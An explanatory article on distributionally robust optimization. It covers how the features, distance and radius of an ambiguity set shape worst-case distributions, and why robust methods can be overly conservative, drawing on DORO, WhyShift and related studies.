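# Choosing the features that define a distributionally robust ambiguity set, and why robust methods can be overly conservative

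## What is an ambiguity set, and why does it matter which features are in it?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of training a predictive model for a population that may differ from the one in the training data. In ordinary training, a modeller picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. In DRO, the modeller first specifies a set of distributions that the model might face, called the ambiguity set (or "uncertainty set" in many papers), and then picks the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set. Which distributions the set contains largely determines which model is chosen.

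Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the idea to Herbert Scarf in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In 1958, Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

Suppose a model with parameters θ predicts an outcome Y from covariates, or features, X. Write ℓ(θ; X, Y) for its loss on one record: a squared error, say, or 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. Ordinary training, whose textbook name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), solves

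$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

DRO puts a worst case where the average was:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; X, Y)].$$

For a fixed model, the supremum is the highest expected loss that any distribution Q in the ambiguity set 𝒰 can produce. The Q that produces it is the worst-case distribution, and it can differ from model to model. The outer minimum then selects the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the problem as a game in which an adversary shifts the test distribution within the set to maximize the expected loss and a learner tries to minimize it.

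One reason to judge a model by its worst case, even though most deployments will not be that bad, is that nobody knows what deployment will look like. Methods for adapting a model to a new population usually need data from that population, and Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a modeller often has none until the model is already in use. Another reason is that a good average can hide a bad result for a few per cent of people. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, cite the more than 10,000 cancer trials that the US National Cancer Institute funds, in which under 5% of participants were non-white. The worst-off group may also be one that nobody thought to list. When Li and colleagues examined a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin,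 its error varied significantly across combinations of age and race, in a way that neither variable showed on its own.

Another reason for robustness is that in medical diagnosis or autonomous driving, the harm from failing on rare inputs can outweigh the benefit of performing well on common ones. There is also a psychological argument, which is that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on an urn whose mix they don't know. Economists have built a theory of choice on that preference, and the survey by Kuhn and colleagues treats this theory as a foundation for DRO. The fact that people have the preference doesn't make it wise, though. None of these reasons determines which distributions belong in the set.

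### Centre, distance and radius

The modeller defines an ambiguity set by making three choices. The first is the centre of the set, called the nominal distribution, which is usually the distribution of the training data. The second is a measure of distance between distributions, together with a radius, which is the farthest a member may lie from the centre. The third is which parts of the distribution may change.

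At radius zero, the set contains only the nominal distribution, and DRO reduces to ERM. A larger radius protects against more distributions but raises the worst-case loss. In *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) say the set should be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, yet small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would lead to overly conservative decisions. These requirements conflict, and *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) still lists setting the radius among the standing problems of the approach.

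One common family of sets works by reweighting the records that the modeller already has. Its measure of distance is an f-divergence,

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and the ratio dQ/dP is the weight that a record receives. In the version that Hu and colleagues write out, each record's loss gets a non-negative weight, the weights average 1, and the average of f over the weights may not exceed the radius. A weight of 3 makes a record count three times; a weight of 0 drops it. Reweighting cannot create a record that the data lack, so if nobody over 90 is in the training data, nobody over 90 is in any distribution in the set. A close relative is the set of all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the population. Here the rule is simply that no weight may exceed 1/α.

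Wasserstein sets work by moving records instead. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) explains the distance with piles of dirt. It is the least work needed to turn one pile into another, where the work grows with the mass moved and how far it travels. Suppose only age can change, distance is measured in years, and the radius is 1. The worst case may then add one year to everybody's age, or ten years to the ages of a tenth of the people. A Wasserstein set therefore includes distributions with records that nobody has observed. This is an advantage when the true distribution is continuous. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that a Wasserstein set with a well-calibrated radius then contains the true distribution with a stated confidence, whereas a ball around a finite sample under the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a common f-divergence)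 never does. It is a drawback when the moves produce absurd records. According to *Structured Credal Learning*, worst-case perturbations often drift away from realistic data into noise. Somebody must also decide how many years of age are equivalent to a move from one region to another, which is already a decision about features.

### Which parts of the distribution may change

The joint distribution of covariates and outcome splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X). An X-shift changes P(X), so the mix of people is different but the outcome depends on their covariates as before. A Y|X-shift changes P(Y|X), so the distribution of outcomes changes among people with the same recorded covariates.

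In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) created an X-shift by resampling Californians in census data so that young people made up 80% of the training data and 20% of the test data. An income classifier's accuracy fell by about 11 points, so a pure X-shift can be serious. Y|X-shifts tend to arise in tabular data because the table omits relevant variables. Medical records may lack diet, exercise or smoking status, and if those differ between two cities, patients with identical records will fall ill at different rates.

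Joint DRO lets the whole distribution of (X, Y) change, while marginal DRO lets only the distribution of some or all of the covariates change. Finer divisions are possible. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) examined how a diagnostic model would perform if clinicians ordered tests differently for the same patients. The worst-case X-shift had a markedly different age distribution, so it tested the model on a different patient population instead of on different ordering habits. A smaller radius would have reduced the age shift without turning it into a shift in test ordering.

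### A worked example with four cells

Take an invented classifier and a population of four equally common cells, with these error rates:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 5% | 15% |
| Old | 25% | 35% |

The average error is (5 + 15 + 25 + 35) / 4 = 20%. Li and colleagues show that the error on the worst subpopulation of share α = 0.25, the worst-off quarter, equals a tail average known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). To compute it, we rank the population by expected loss and average over the worst quarter. The result depends on what information we may use for the ranking.

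If (X, Y) may change jointly, the ranking can use the outcomes, so it can pick out individual mistakes. Suppose the classifier makes 20 mistakes among 100 people. The worst quarter is then the 20 misclassified people plus 5 who were classified correctly, and the worst-case error is 20 / 25 = 80%.

If both covariates may change but the outcome's dependence on them may not, the ranking can place one cell above another but cannot separate wrong predictions from right ones within a cell. The old-south cell has the highest error rate and exactly fills the quarter, so the worst-case error is that cell's error rate, 35%.

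If only age may change, the worst quarter consists of old people, with the usual mix of regions among the old. That mix is half and half, so the error is (25 + 35) / 2 = 30%. (The old are half of the population, so the quarter takes in only every second one of them, chosen without regard to region.)

If only region may change, the worst quarter consists of southerners with the usual mix of ages, and the error is (15 + 35) / 2 = 25%.

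So the same classifier, with the same data and the same α, has a worst-case error of 80%, 35%, 30% or 25%, depending on the ambiguity set. The large gap is between the joint set and the rest. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) show that the joint figure is always an upper bound on the marginal one, and they consider it often too conservative. Their explanation is that the worst case over the joint set depends on people's observed losses, which include bad luck, while the worst case over the marginal set depends on their expected losses given their covariates.

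No X-shift could raise the error in this example to 80%, because any mixture of the four cells has an error between 5% and 35% as long as each cell keeps its error rate. To reach 80%, the error rates within the cells must rise. If the 5 correct predictions come evenly from all the correct ones, the error rises from 5% to about 46% among young northerners and from 35% to about 90% among old southerners. An unrecorded variable could perhaps cause this, but the calculation gives no reason to expect it.

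The 35% also depends on the assumption that the cells keep their error rates. Duchi and colleagues warn that this assumption can be too optimistic. For example, unmeasured differences in income or location may affect whether offenders with identical records reoffend.

The choice also matters to someone who only wants a pass-or-fail result. Li and colleagues suggest fixing the highest acceptable loss, then finding the smallest subpopulation share whose worst-case loss stays within that limit. With a limit of 30%, the four-cell classifier passes for subpopulations of any size if only age may shift. If both covariates may shift, it passes for shares down to one half, where the worst subpopulation is the entire old group. Under the joint set, it passes only for shares down to two thirds (20 / 30).

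### Two meanings of "overly conservative"

People may call a robust method overly conservative because the worst-case loss it estimates is far higher than any loss that will occur in deployment, or because the model it selects does worse than an ordinary one wherever it is used. Either fault can occur without the other.

The 80% is a pessimistic estimate if, in practice, only the shares of the four cells change, and it might lead a hospital or a bank to shelve a useful classifier. But it need not lead to a poor choice between classifiers. With a loss of 0 or 1, the joint worst case at share α is the average error divided by α, capped at 100%, so below the cap it ranks classifiers exactly as the average error does. Hu and colleagues prove the same for f-divergence sets. They find the result disappointing because minimizing the worst-case error then produces the classifier that is best for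 the training distribution, with no extra robustness. They attribute this to the losses used in classification and to the excessive width of the set.

DRO can also select a poor model when the worst-case error is much less alarming. Consider a second, "flat" classifier with an error of 26% in every cell. If the ambiguity set covers shifts in both age and region, the original classifier has a worst-case error of 35% and the flat one 26%, so DRO selects the flat one. But if only the mix of regions changes after deployment, the original classifier's error will lie between 15%, if everyone is in the north, and 25%, if everyone is in the south. The flat classifier's error will still be 26%, so including age in the set has led DRO to select the model that is worse for every possible mix of regions. If the set covered only shifts in region, the worst-case errors would be 25% and 26%, and DRO would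 select the original classifier.

But if the age mix does change, a modeller who left age out would have done better to include it. In a population made up entirely of old people, the original classifier errs 30% of the time, while the flat one still errs 26% of the time.

When losses can take values other than 0 and 1, a joint set can also protect the wrong people. Duchi and colleagues give a small regression example in which 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and are very noisy, while the other 15% lie to the left and have no noise. ERM fits a line through the origin with a slope of 1, which suits the majority but leaves the left-hand group with an average loss of 1, against about 0.8 on the right. A slope near 0 would treat the two groups about equally. The worst-case distribution for joint DRO consists mostly of points on the right, because noise gives some of them the largest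 observed losses, and the resulting bound overstates the true worst-case loss. Marginal DRO instead gives more weight to the left-hand group.

It is harder to tell on real data whether robust methods choose poor models. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large study of patient subpopulations, tested several training methods meant to help the worst-off group. None consistently beat ERM trained on the whole dataset, even on worst-case performance, but this does not mean they did worse everywhere. Duchi and Namkoong report more favourable results. In a number of their experiments, joint DRO lowered the loss on hard inputs while moderately worsening average performance.

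## What does the worst-case distribution look like?

A fixed model has losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ on the n training records. The worst-case distribution is the one in the ambiguity set with the highest expected loss. When the set only allows reweighting of the records, this distribution can be written as a short formula.

### Reweighting: CVaR and KL sets

When the ambiguity set contains all subpopulations with a share of at least α, the worst-case distribution gives weight 1/α to the α share of records with the highest losses and no weight to the rest. This is because no weight can exceed 1/α, and if a record were below that limit while one with a lower loss had some weight, moving weight from the lower loss to the higher one, within the limit, would raise the expected loss. With α = 0.1, the tenth of records with the highest losses count ten times each and the rest get no weight.

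The expected loss under these weights is the CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, use an equivalent formula that is easier to optimize:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\right\}.$$

The best η is the loss that a share α of the records exceed. In the four-cell example with α = 0.25, the best η is 0 and the formula gives 0.2 / 0.25 = 80%, as before.

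A Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball is the f-divergence set with f(w) = w log w. Here the worst case maximizes the average of wᵢℓᵢ, subject to the weights averaging 1 and the average of wᵢ log wᵢ staying within the radius ρ. With a multiplier λ for the radius and μ for the average, setting the derivative for each record to zero gives

$$\ell_i-\lambda(\log w_i+1)-\mu=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\exp(\ell_j/\lambda)}.$$

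The modeller chooses the radius ρ, and λ is then set so that the reweighted distribution's divergence from the empirical distribution is exactly ρ. Hu and colleagues find this λ by binary search. When ρ is small, λ is large and the weights are nearly equal. As ρ grows, λ falls and more weight moves to records with high losses. Every record keeps some weight, and a record whose loss is higher than another's by d gets exp(d/λ) times as much weight.

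Both formulas depend on age, region and outcome only through the loss, so two people with the same loss get the same weight however different they are (apart from ties at the CVaR cut-off). If the model was right about one person and wrong about another with identical covariates, their weights differ.

### A KL ball around the four cells

The classifier in the four-cell example errs on 20% of people. Suppose we want the KL ball whose worst case raises this to 50%. The errors make up a fifth of the records and must carry half of the weight, so each one gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Each correct record gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The radius this takes is

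$$0.2\times 2.5\,\ln 2.5+0.8\times 0.625\,\ln 0.625\approx 0.458-0.235=0.223.$$

An error weighs four times as much as a correct prediction, so exp(1/λ) = 4 and λ is about 0.72.

These weights also change what happens inside each cell. In the old-south cell, errors contribute 0.35 × 2.5 = 0.875 and correct predictions contribute 0.65 × 0.625 = 0.406, so the error rate becomes 0.875 / 1.281, or about 68%. The same calculation for every cell gives:

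| Cell | Share before | Share in the worst case | Error before | Error in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, north | 25% | 18% | 5% | 17% |
| Young, south | 25% | 23% | 15% | 41% |
| Old, north | 25% | 27% | 25% | 57% |
| Old, south | 25% | 32% | 35% | 68% |

A classifier that sees only age and region gives everybody in a cell the same prediction. Suppose it predicts that old southerners will fall ill. In the training data 65% of them do, but in the worst case only 32% do, so the more common outcome in that cell is reversed, as it is among old northerners. The modeller chose a single number, 0.223, and did not specify that the way the outcome depends on age and region might change, but the worst case changes it in all four cells.

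It did so because shifting weight from correct predictions to errors raises the loss most for a given KL divergence. An error and a correct prediction differ in loss by 1, while the cells differ in expected loss by at most 0.3. If the cells' shares changed as in the table but their error rates did not, the average error would rise only from 20% to about 22%. KL divergence is exactly the sum of a term for the change in the cells' shares and a term for the changes within cells, and here the first term is only about a tenth of the 0.223. If the whole radius were used to change the shares, the worst-case error would be about 27%.

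### Label noise and outliers

With 0-1 loss, every error gets the same weight. Models are usually trained on a loss that also depends on confidence, which makes the weights much more uneven. The log loss of a record is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded outcome, so the KL formula gives the record a weight proportional to p to the power −1/λ. With λ = 1, a borderline record with p = 0.5 weighs only 1.8 times as much as one with p = 0.9, while a record with p = 0.01 weighs 90 times as much.

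A record with p = 0.01 might belong to a kind of person for whom the model predicts poorly, or it might be a typing error. If somebody recorded a healthy patient as ill, a good model will give the recorded label a low probability, and the lower that probability, the more weight the record gets. CVaR can also give wrong labels too much weight. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong, the model has learned the true pattern well enough that these records have the highest losses, and α is 10%. Then wrong labels make up 20% of the worst-case distribution, ten times their share of the data.

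Zhai and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend within two years, with 5,049 training records. They measured average accuracy and accuracy on the worst of four overlapping groups (white people, others, men and women). Both CVaR training and training with another f-divergence set did worse than ERM on both measures, and accuracy fluctuated during training. The training loss fell steadily, so the optimizer was working.

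They then trained an ERM model, removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 records were gone. On what was left, the robust methods became accurate and stable. That test is hard to interpret, because a high loss marks hard cases as well as faulty ones, and Zhai and colleagues concede that the procedure doesn't remove exactly the outliers. Their next test is cleaner. They flipped 20% of the labels in the reduced dataset at random, which barely affected ERM but clearly damaged both robust methods. (A fifth is a lot of wrong labels, though.)

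Their remedy, DORO, adds one step. In each batch of training data, the algorithm sorts the losses, throws out the highest ε share, and applies DRO to the remainder. In effect it takes the most favourable view of which records are contaminated and then the least favourable view of the population that is left. These are the accuracies for the worst group, in per cent:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
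|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

On the one tabular dataset, DORO beats ERM by about a third of a percentage point. The gains on images and text are larger, but all of these figures depend on a favorable way of picking the final model. For each method, Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to select the version with the best worst-group accuracy. They say selection without such labels is very hard and leave it as an open question. They also say DORO improves both average and worst-group accuracy on every dataset, but for the other f-divergence set, average accuracy on CelebA fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, within the margin of error.

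On CelebA, the α that gave the best worst-group accuracy was much larger for every robust method than the set's definition would suggest. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, which suggests α = 0.008, but the best value for both versions of DORO was 0.25. One likely reason is that the 0.8% of examples with the highest losses are largely outliers, while the worst quarter includes enough ordinary examples to learn from.

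Discarding high losses cannot tell a wrong label from a neglected person either. If a small group has very high losses, DORO may throw out that group. The theoretical guarantee weakens accordingly. Zhai and colleagues bound the worst group's loss by the larger of two terms: three times the DORO loss, and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

where σ² bounds the mean squared loss. With 1% contamination, this second term is about 1.2σ for a group that makes up a quarter of the population. For a group that makes up 1% it is about 30σ, which guarantees very little.

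### Why a 50% worst-case error may not change the choice of classifier

The worst-case error of 50% in the KL example does not affect which classifier is chosen. The previous section gave this result from Hu and colleagues, and the four-cell weights show why it holds. With 0-1 loss, every record is either an error or a correct prediction. If a worst-case distribution gave different weights to records within either group, we could replace those weights with the group's average. The expected loss would stay the same and, because f is convex, the divergence could not rise. So some worst-case distribution has one weight for errors and one for correct predictions, and its error rate depends on the classifier only through the average error. Hu and colleagues prove that this worst-case error rate rises whenever the average error rises, until it reaches 100%.

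The flat classifier from the previous section has an error of 26% in every cell. With the radius of 0.223, its worst-case error is about 58%, compared with 50% for the original classifier, so DRO selects the original, as ERM does. The flat classifier's even performance across cells gives it no advantage here, although it decided the choice when only the mix of cells could change.

A team that tunes its settings (such as the strength of a penalty) by the worst-case 0-1 error over an f-divergence ball will choose the settings with the lowest average error, as long as the worst-case errors are below 100%. It may mistakenly believe that it has chosen for robustness.

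Training uses a substitute for the 0-1 loss, such as log loss, because optimizers cannot easily minimize the 0-1 loss itself. Losses then vary among the errors and among the correct predictions, so the number of errors no longer determines the worst case. For example, one model might give the recorded outcome a probability of 0.8 for nine people in ten and 0.05 for the tenth, while a less confident model gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both misclassify one person in ten. The average log loss is 0.50 for the first model and 0.55 for the second, so ERM selects the first. Over the worst tenth of losses, the averages are 3.00 and 0.92, so DRO with a CVaR set at α = 0.1 selects the second.

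The DRO model is different, and better for anybody who acts on the predicted probabilities, but both models make the same number of mistakes. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the general pattern in classification, where robustness in the training loss need not bring robustness in the error rate. They prove that any stationary point of training with an f-divergence set (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a "steeper" loss, which gives more weight to records that already have a high loss. They also show that if the model can represent any function and the modeller knows the training distribution exactly, training with an f-divergence set leads to the same decisions as ERM, at least wherever the worst-case distribution puts any weight.

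Real models are limited and real data are finite, so the decisions can differ in practice. Hu and colleagues compared DRO with ERM on eight datasets, using linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. DRO had a higher average error on all eight, from 15.4% against 15.3% on a census income dataset to 30.8% against 25.2% on satellite images. Under the worst change in the mix of outcome classes, DRO had a lower error than ERM on two datasets, tied on one and had a higher error on five. A model that does worse both on average and under a plausible shift is overly conservative in the more damaging sense, though some of these gaps are small enough to be noise.

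On CelebA, however, plain CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy from 54% to 66%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. So the substitute loss can produce a classifier that treats groups quite differently, and the theorem about unlimited models doesn't rule this out. Some of the gain may come from using group labels to pick the best checkpoint in an unstable training run.

### Wasserstein sets: moving records

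CVaR and KL sets around the training data cannot contain a record that nobody observed. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, warn that this could hurt a model's performance on new data. A Wasserstein set has no such limit, so its worst case has a different shape. Write z for a possible record, zᵢ for an observed one, and d(z, zᵢ) for the distance between them. For a wide class of losses, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the worst-case expected loss equals

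$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sup_{z}\big[\ell(z)-\gamma\,d(z,z_i)\big]\right\},$$

where N is the number of records and ρ is the radius.

The number γ is a penalty per unit of distance. The worst-case distribution moves each record to the point where its loss, minus γ times the distance moved, is highest. A record just short of a steep rise in the loss therefore moves up it, while a record already at a peak stays where it is. Minimizing over γ sets the penalty so that the average distance moved fits within the radius.

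Usually the radius is used up when only part of a record's probability has moved. According to *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), there is a worst-case distribution in which at least N − 1 of the N records move whole or stay in place and at most one splits between two places, so it has at most N + 1 points.

Splitting a record can be necessary to reach the worst case, as Kuhn and colleagues show with a single record at 0. In their example, the loss is zero up to 1 and then rises one for one, values above 2 are impossible, and the radius is 1. If the whole record moves, it can only reach 1, where the loss is still zero. If half of it moves to 2, where the loss is 1, the expected loss is 0.5, which is the highest that any distribution in the set can produce.

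Without that upper limit, there is no worst-case distribution. Moving a tenth of the record to 10 gives an expected loss of 0.9, and moving a hundredth to 100 gives 0.99. As smaller pieces move farther, the expected loss approaches 1 but never reaches it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a similar example to show that a worst case may not exist. It does exist if the possible values form a closed and bounded set, or if the loss is concave. Limits on the values in a table, such as ages between 0 and 110, therefore help ensure that a worst case exists, as well as keeping the values realistic.

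The worst-case distribution also depends on how the distance between records is measured. If any two different records count as equally far apart, moving a record a long way uses no more of the allowed distance than moving it slightly. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* notes that the Wasserstein distance then equals total variation, another common distance between distributions, and that the decisions become rather conservative.

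### Few support points, and whether realism matters

Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, report a common criticism of DRO. Under many popular ambiguity sets, the worst-case distribution is discrete and has only a few support points (values with positive probability), even though the true distribution may be continuous. DRO then protects against unlikely scenarios, which makes its decisions conservative.

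In Scarf's newsvendor problem, the classic example, a shop orders 100 papers and knows that demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. The worst-case demand is then either 70 or 130, with equal probability. Tsang and Shehadeh also cite a set defined by the mean and the mean absolute deviation. For a certain class of losses with m uncertain quantities, the worst-case distribution in this set has 2m + 1 support points, so ten quantities give 21 points.

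The criticism is strong for these sets, which constrain only a few moments of the distribution. The worst case has two points or 21 whether the modeller has fifty records or fifty million. Kuhn and colleagues note in their survey that very different distributions can share the same moments, so such sets always include implausible ones that ample data could rule out. The number of points is a weak objection to a Wasserstein set, because the worst case has at most N + 1 points when the training data have N, and people don't reject ERM for using a discrete distribution. It matters more where the moved records end up, just as it matters in a KL ball which records get the extra weight.

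Defenders of DRO can reply that the worst case is only a means of choosing a model, and that it can do this well without being realistic. Let a model predict income as a slope b times age plus a constant, take the absolute error as the loss, and let only age move, with a radius of ρ years. In the formula above, a price γ below |b| makes it worthwhile to move a record any distance, so the supremum is infinite. At a price of |b| or more, no move pays. The best price is therefore exactly |b|, and the worst-case loss is

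$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|y_i-b\,x_i-c|+\rho\,|b|,$$

where xᵢ is age, yᵢ is income and c is the constant. Minimizing this is ordinary training plus a penalty on steep slopes. Such penalties, known as regularization, are a standard way to stop a model from fitting the accidents of one sample.

Many different distributions reach this worst case. With a radius of one year, one of them makes everybody a year older or younger, whichever increases the error. Another changes the age of one person in a thousand by a thousand years and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The second is far less plausible than the first, but both give a penalty of |b|. Ruling out impossible ages would remove the second without changing the fitted model, provided everybody's age could still change by a year.

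Chen and Paschalidis recount a similar result for linear regression with several features. If an adversary can perturb each feature's column of data by a bounded amount, the robust problem becomes regression with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, as in the LASSO method. The worst perturbation changes each person's features in proportion to the model's error on that person. LASSO is useful even though no natural process would perturb the data this way. Kuhn and colleagues suggest in their survey that such links help explain why regularization works well in practice.

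The reply holds for a modeller who cares only about the fitted model, but not for every use of DRO. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also recommend worst-case distributions for stress tests, where the distribution needs to be realistic. A hospital that hears of a possible 50% error rate needs to know whether the outcome could reverse among its older patients. Not every ambiguity set produces a helpful penalty, either. The set in the age example penalizes steep slopes, which makes the model more stable, whereas an f-divergence set amounts to a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

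Treating the worst case as a device also changes how to set the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the formula that guarantees the set contains the true distribution with high probability, because it makes the solutions too conservative. The formula's constants are loose, it doesn't take account of the data at hand, and the worst-case loss can be a valid upper bound even when the true distribution lies outside the set. They suggest choosing the radius by cross-validation, based on performance on records held out from training. This works well against overfitting. But if the held-out records come from the same population as the training data, cross-validation cannot determine how large a radius the model needs for a population that has changed.

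## Do worst-case distributions resemble the shifts that occur?

Modellers need data from more than one population to find out how populations differ. Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang, Peng Cui and Hongseok Namkoong built WhyShift, a large testbed of such data in tabular form. In their tests, the worst-case distributions from DRO did not resemble the populations that models actually encounter, and robust methods did no better than ordinary methods on those populations.

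The study's size differs between versions. The 2023 conference version by Liu and colleagues covers 5 datasets, 22 methods and more than 86,000 configurations, each of which is one method with one choice of settings. A July 2024 revision, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, covers 5 datasets and 60,000 configurations. An August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of training and target populations, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Namkoong's CV (2025) lists the August 2025 version as under second-round review at the journal *Management Science*.

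### What changes between real populations

When a model loses accuracy in a new place, the cause may be an X-shift, a Y|X-shift or both. Liu and colleagues separate the two with a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. The difficulty is that we can only compare outcomes for a kind of person who appears in both populations. The method therefore goes by way of a shared population S, in which a kind of person is common only if it is common in both the training population P and the target population Q. Write L_P(X) for the model's expected loss on people with covariates X in the training population, and L_Q(X) for the same in the target. The change in loss is then the sum of three steps:

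$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[L_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[L_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]\big).$$

The first and last steps change only the mix of people, so together they make up the X-shift. The middle step keeps the mix fixed and changes the losses, so it is the Y|X-shift.

For example, suppose 80% of the training population is young but only 20% of the target population is. The model errs on 10% of the young and 30% of the old in training, and on 20% of the young and 40% of the old in the target. Its overall error rises from 14% to 36%. The shared population is half young and half old. Moving to that mix at the training error rates raises the error to 20%, switching to the target error rates raises it to 30%, and moving to the target mix raises it to 36%. The X-shift accounts for 12 of the 22 points and the Y|X-shift for the other 10.

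Nobody can list the cells like this when there are many covariates. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict which population a record came from, and give the most weight to records that it cannot classify with confidence.

These are the results for seven pairs in the 2023 version. The drops are for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees.

| Training and target population | Outcome | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to change in Y given X | R² |
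|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moved house in the past year | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
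| Younger to older Californians (resampled) | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column gives the R² of a linear fit between training and target accuracy across all configurations of the 22 methods. Where X-shifts dominate, in the last two rows, configurations that are more accurate on the training population are usually more accurate on the target too. Where Y|X-shifts dominate, this link is weak. It almost disappears for road accidents, so knowing which model is most accurate in California helps very little in predicting which will be best in Oregon.

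Liu and colleagues picked these pairs to show a range of shifts, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is. In their introduction, they write that Y|X-shifts are the main cause in 80% of 169 pairs with a drop of more than 8 points. Later they write that Y|X-shifts account for over half of the drop in 87.2% of those 169 pairs, and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. They don't give the cutoff for "main cause" behind the 80% figure, but it would fit one between 50% and 60%.

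The number 169 is also puzzling. The six natural settings have 50, 50, 50, 13, 3 and 3 possible targets, which add up to 169 with the small drops included, and one pair in the table lost only 6.4 points. No whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2% or 70.2%, but 41 and 33 out of 47 do, so these percentages probably describe a smaller group of pairs with large drops. Whichever percentage is right, Y|X-shifts cause most of the performance loss in a large majority of the pairs that Liu and colleagues measured.

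It is less clear how far this generalizes. Of the 169 pairs, 150 use data from the same census survey and go from California, Mississippi or Nebraska to another state or Puerto Rico, so the pairs are far from independent. Whether a shift counts as a Y|X-shift also depends on which columns the table has. Cai and colleagues trained an employment classifier on West Virginia without using education, then applied it to Maryland. The decomposition showed a Y|X-shift because education affects employment but was not among the model's features.

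Moves between demographic groups look different from moves between states. For five older benchmark tasks, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group (white men, in one dataset) and tested it on the smallest (non-white women). They then compared its error with that of the best model for the smaller group:

$$\text{relative regret}=\frac{\text{error of the model trained on } P}{\text{lowest possible error on } Q}-1,$$

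with both errors measured on the target Q. The regret was small in all five, which suggests that the outcome depended on the covariates in much the same way in both groups. (It doesn't prove it, because outcome rates can change without changing the best prediction.) An ambiguity set that only allows X-shifts may be adequate for such groups. For a move between states, it would leave out the shift behind most of the lost accuracy.

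### Comparing the worst case with real states

Joint DRO does allow Y|X-shifts, but the ones in its worst case may not be the ones that occur. In the 2024 slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong trains a DRO model on Californian data and extracts its worst-case distribution. He then compares accuracy on this distribution with the accuracy of logistic regression models trained on each real state. He concludes that the worst case does not match the real targets, and notes that even the accuracy for California, where the training data come from, is low.

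In another test, Namkoong and his colleagues took the worst-case distribution from DRO with a KL set and trained two tree methods on it, XGBoost and the similar LightGBM. They then tested the trees on 50 target states. When the task was to predict whether a low-income person who is not eligible for Medicare has public health insurance, accuracy in the worst state improved, but overall accuracy across the target states fell "a lot", in Namkoong's words. He calls the worst case "still conservative". He makes the same criticism for income prediction in *Week 2*, a lecture from February 2025.

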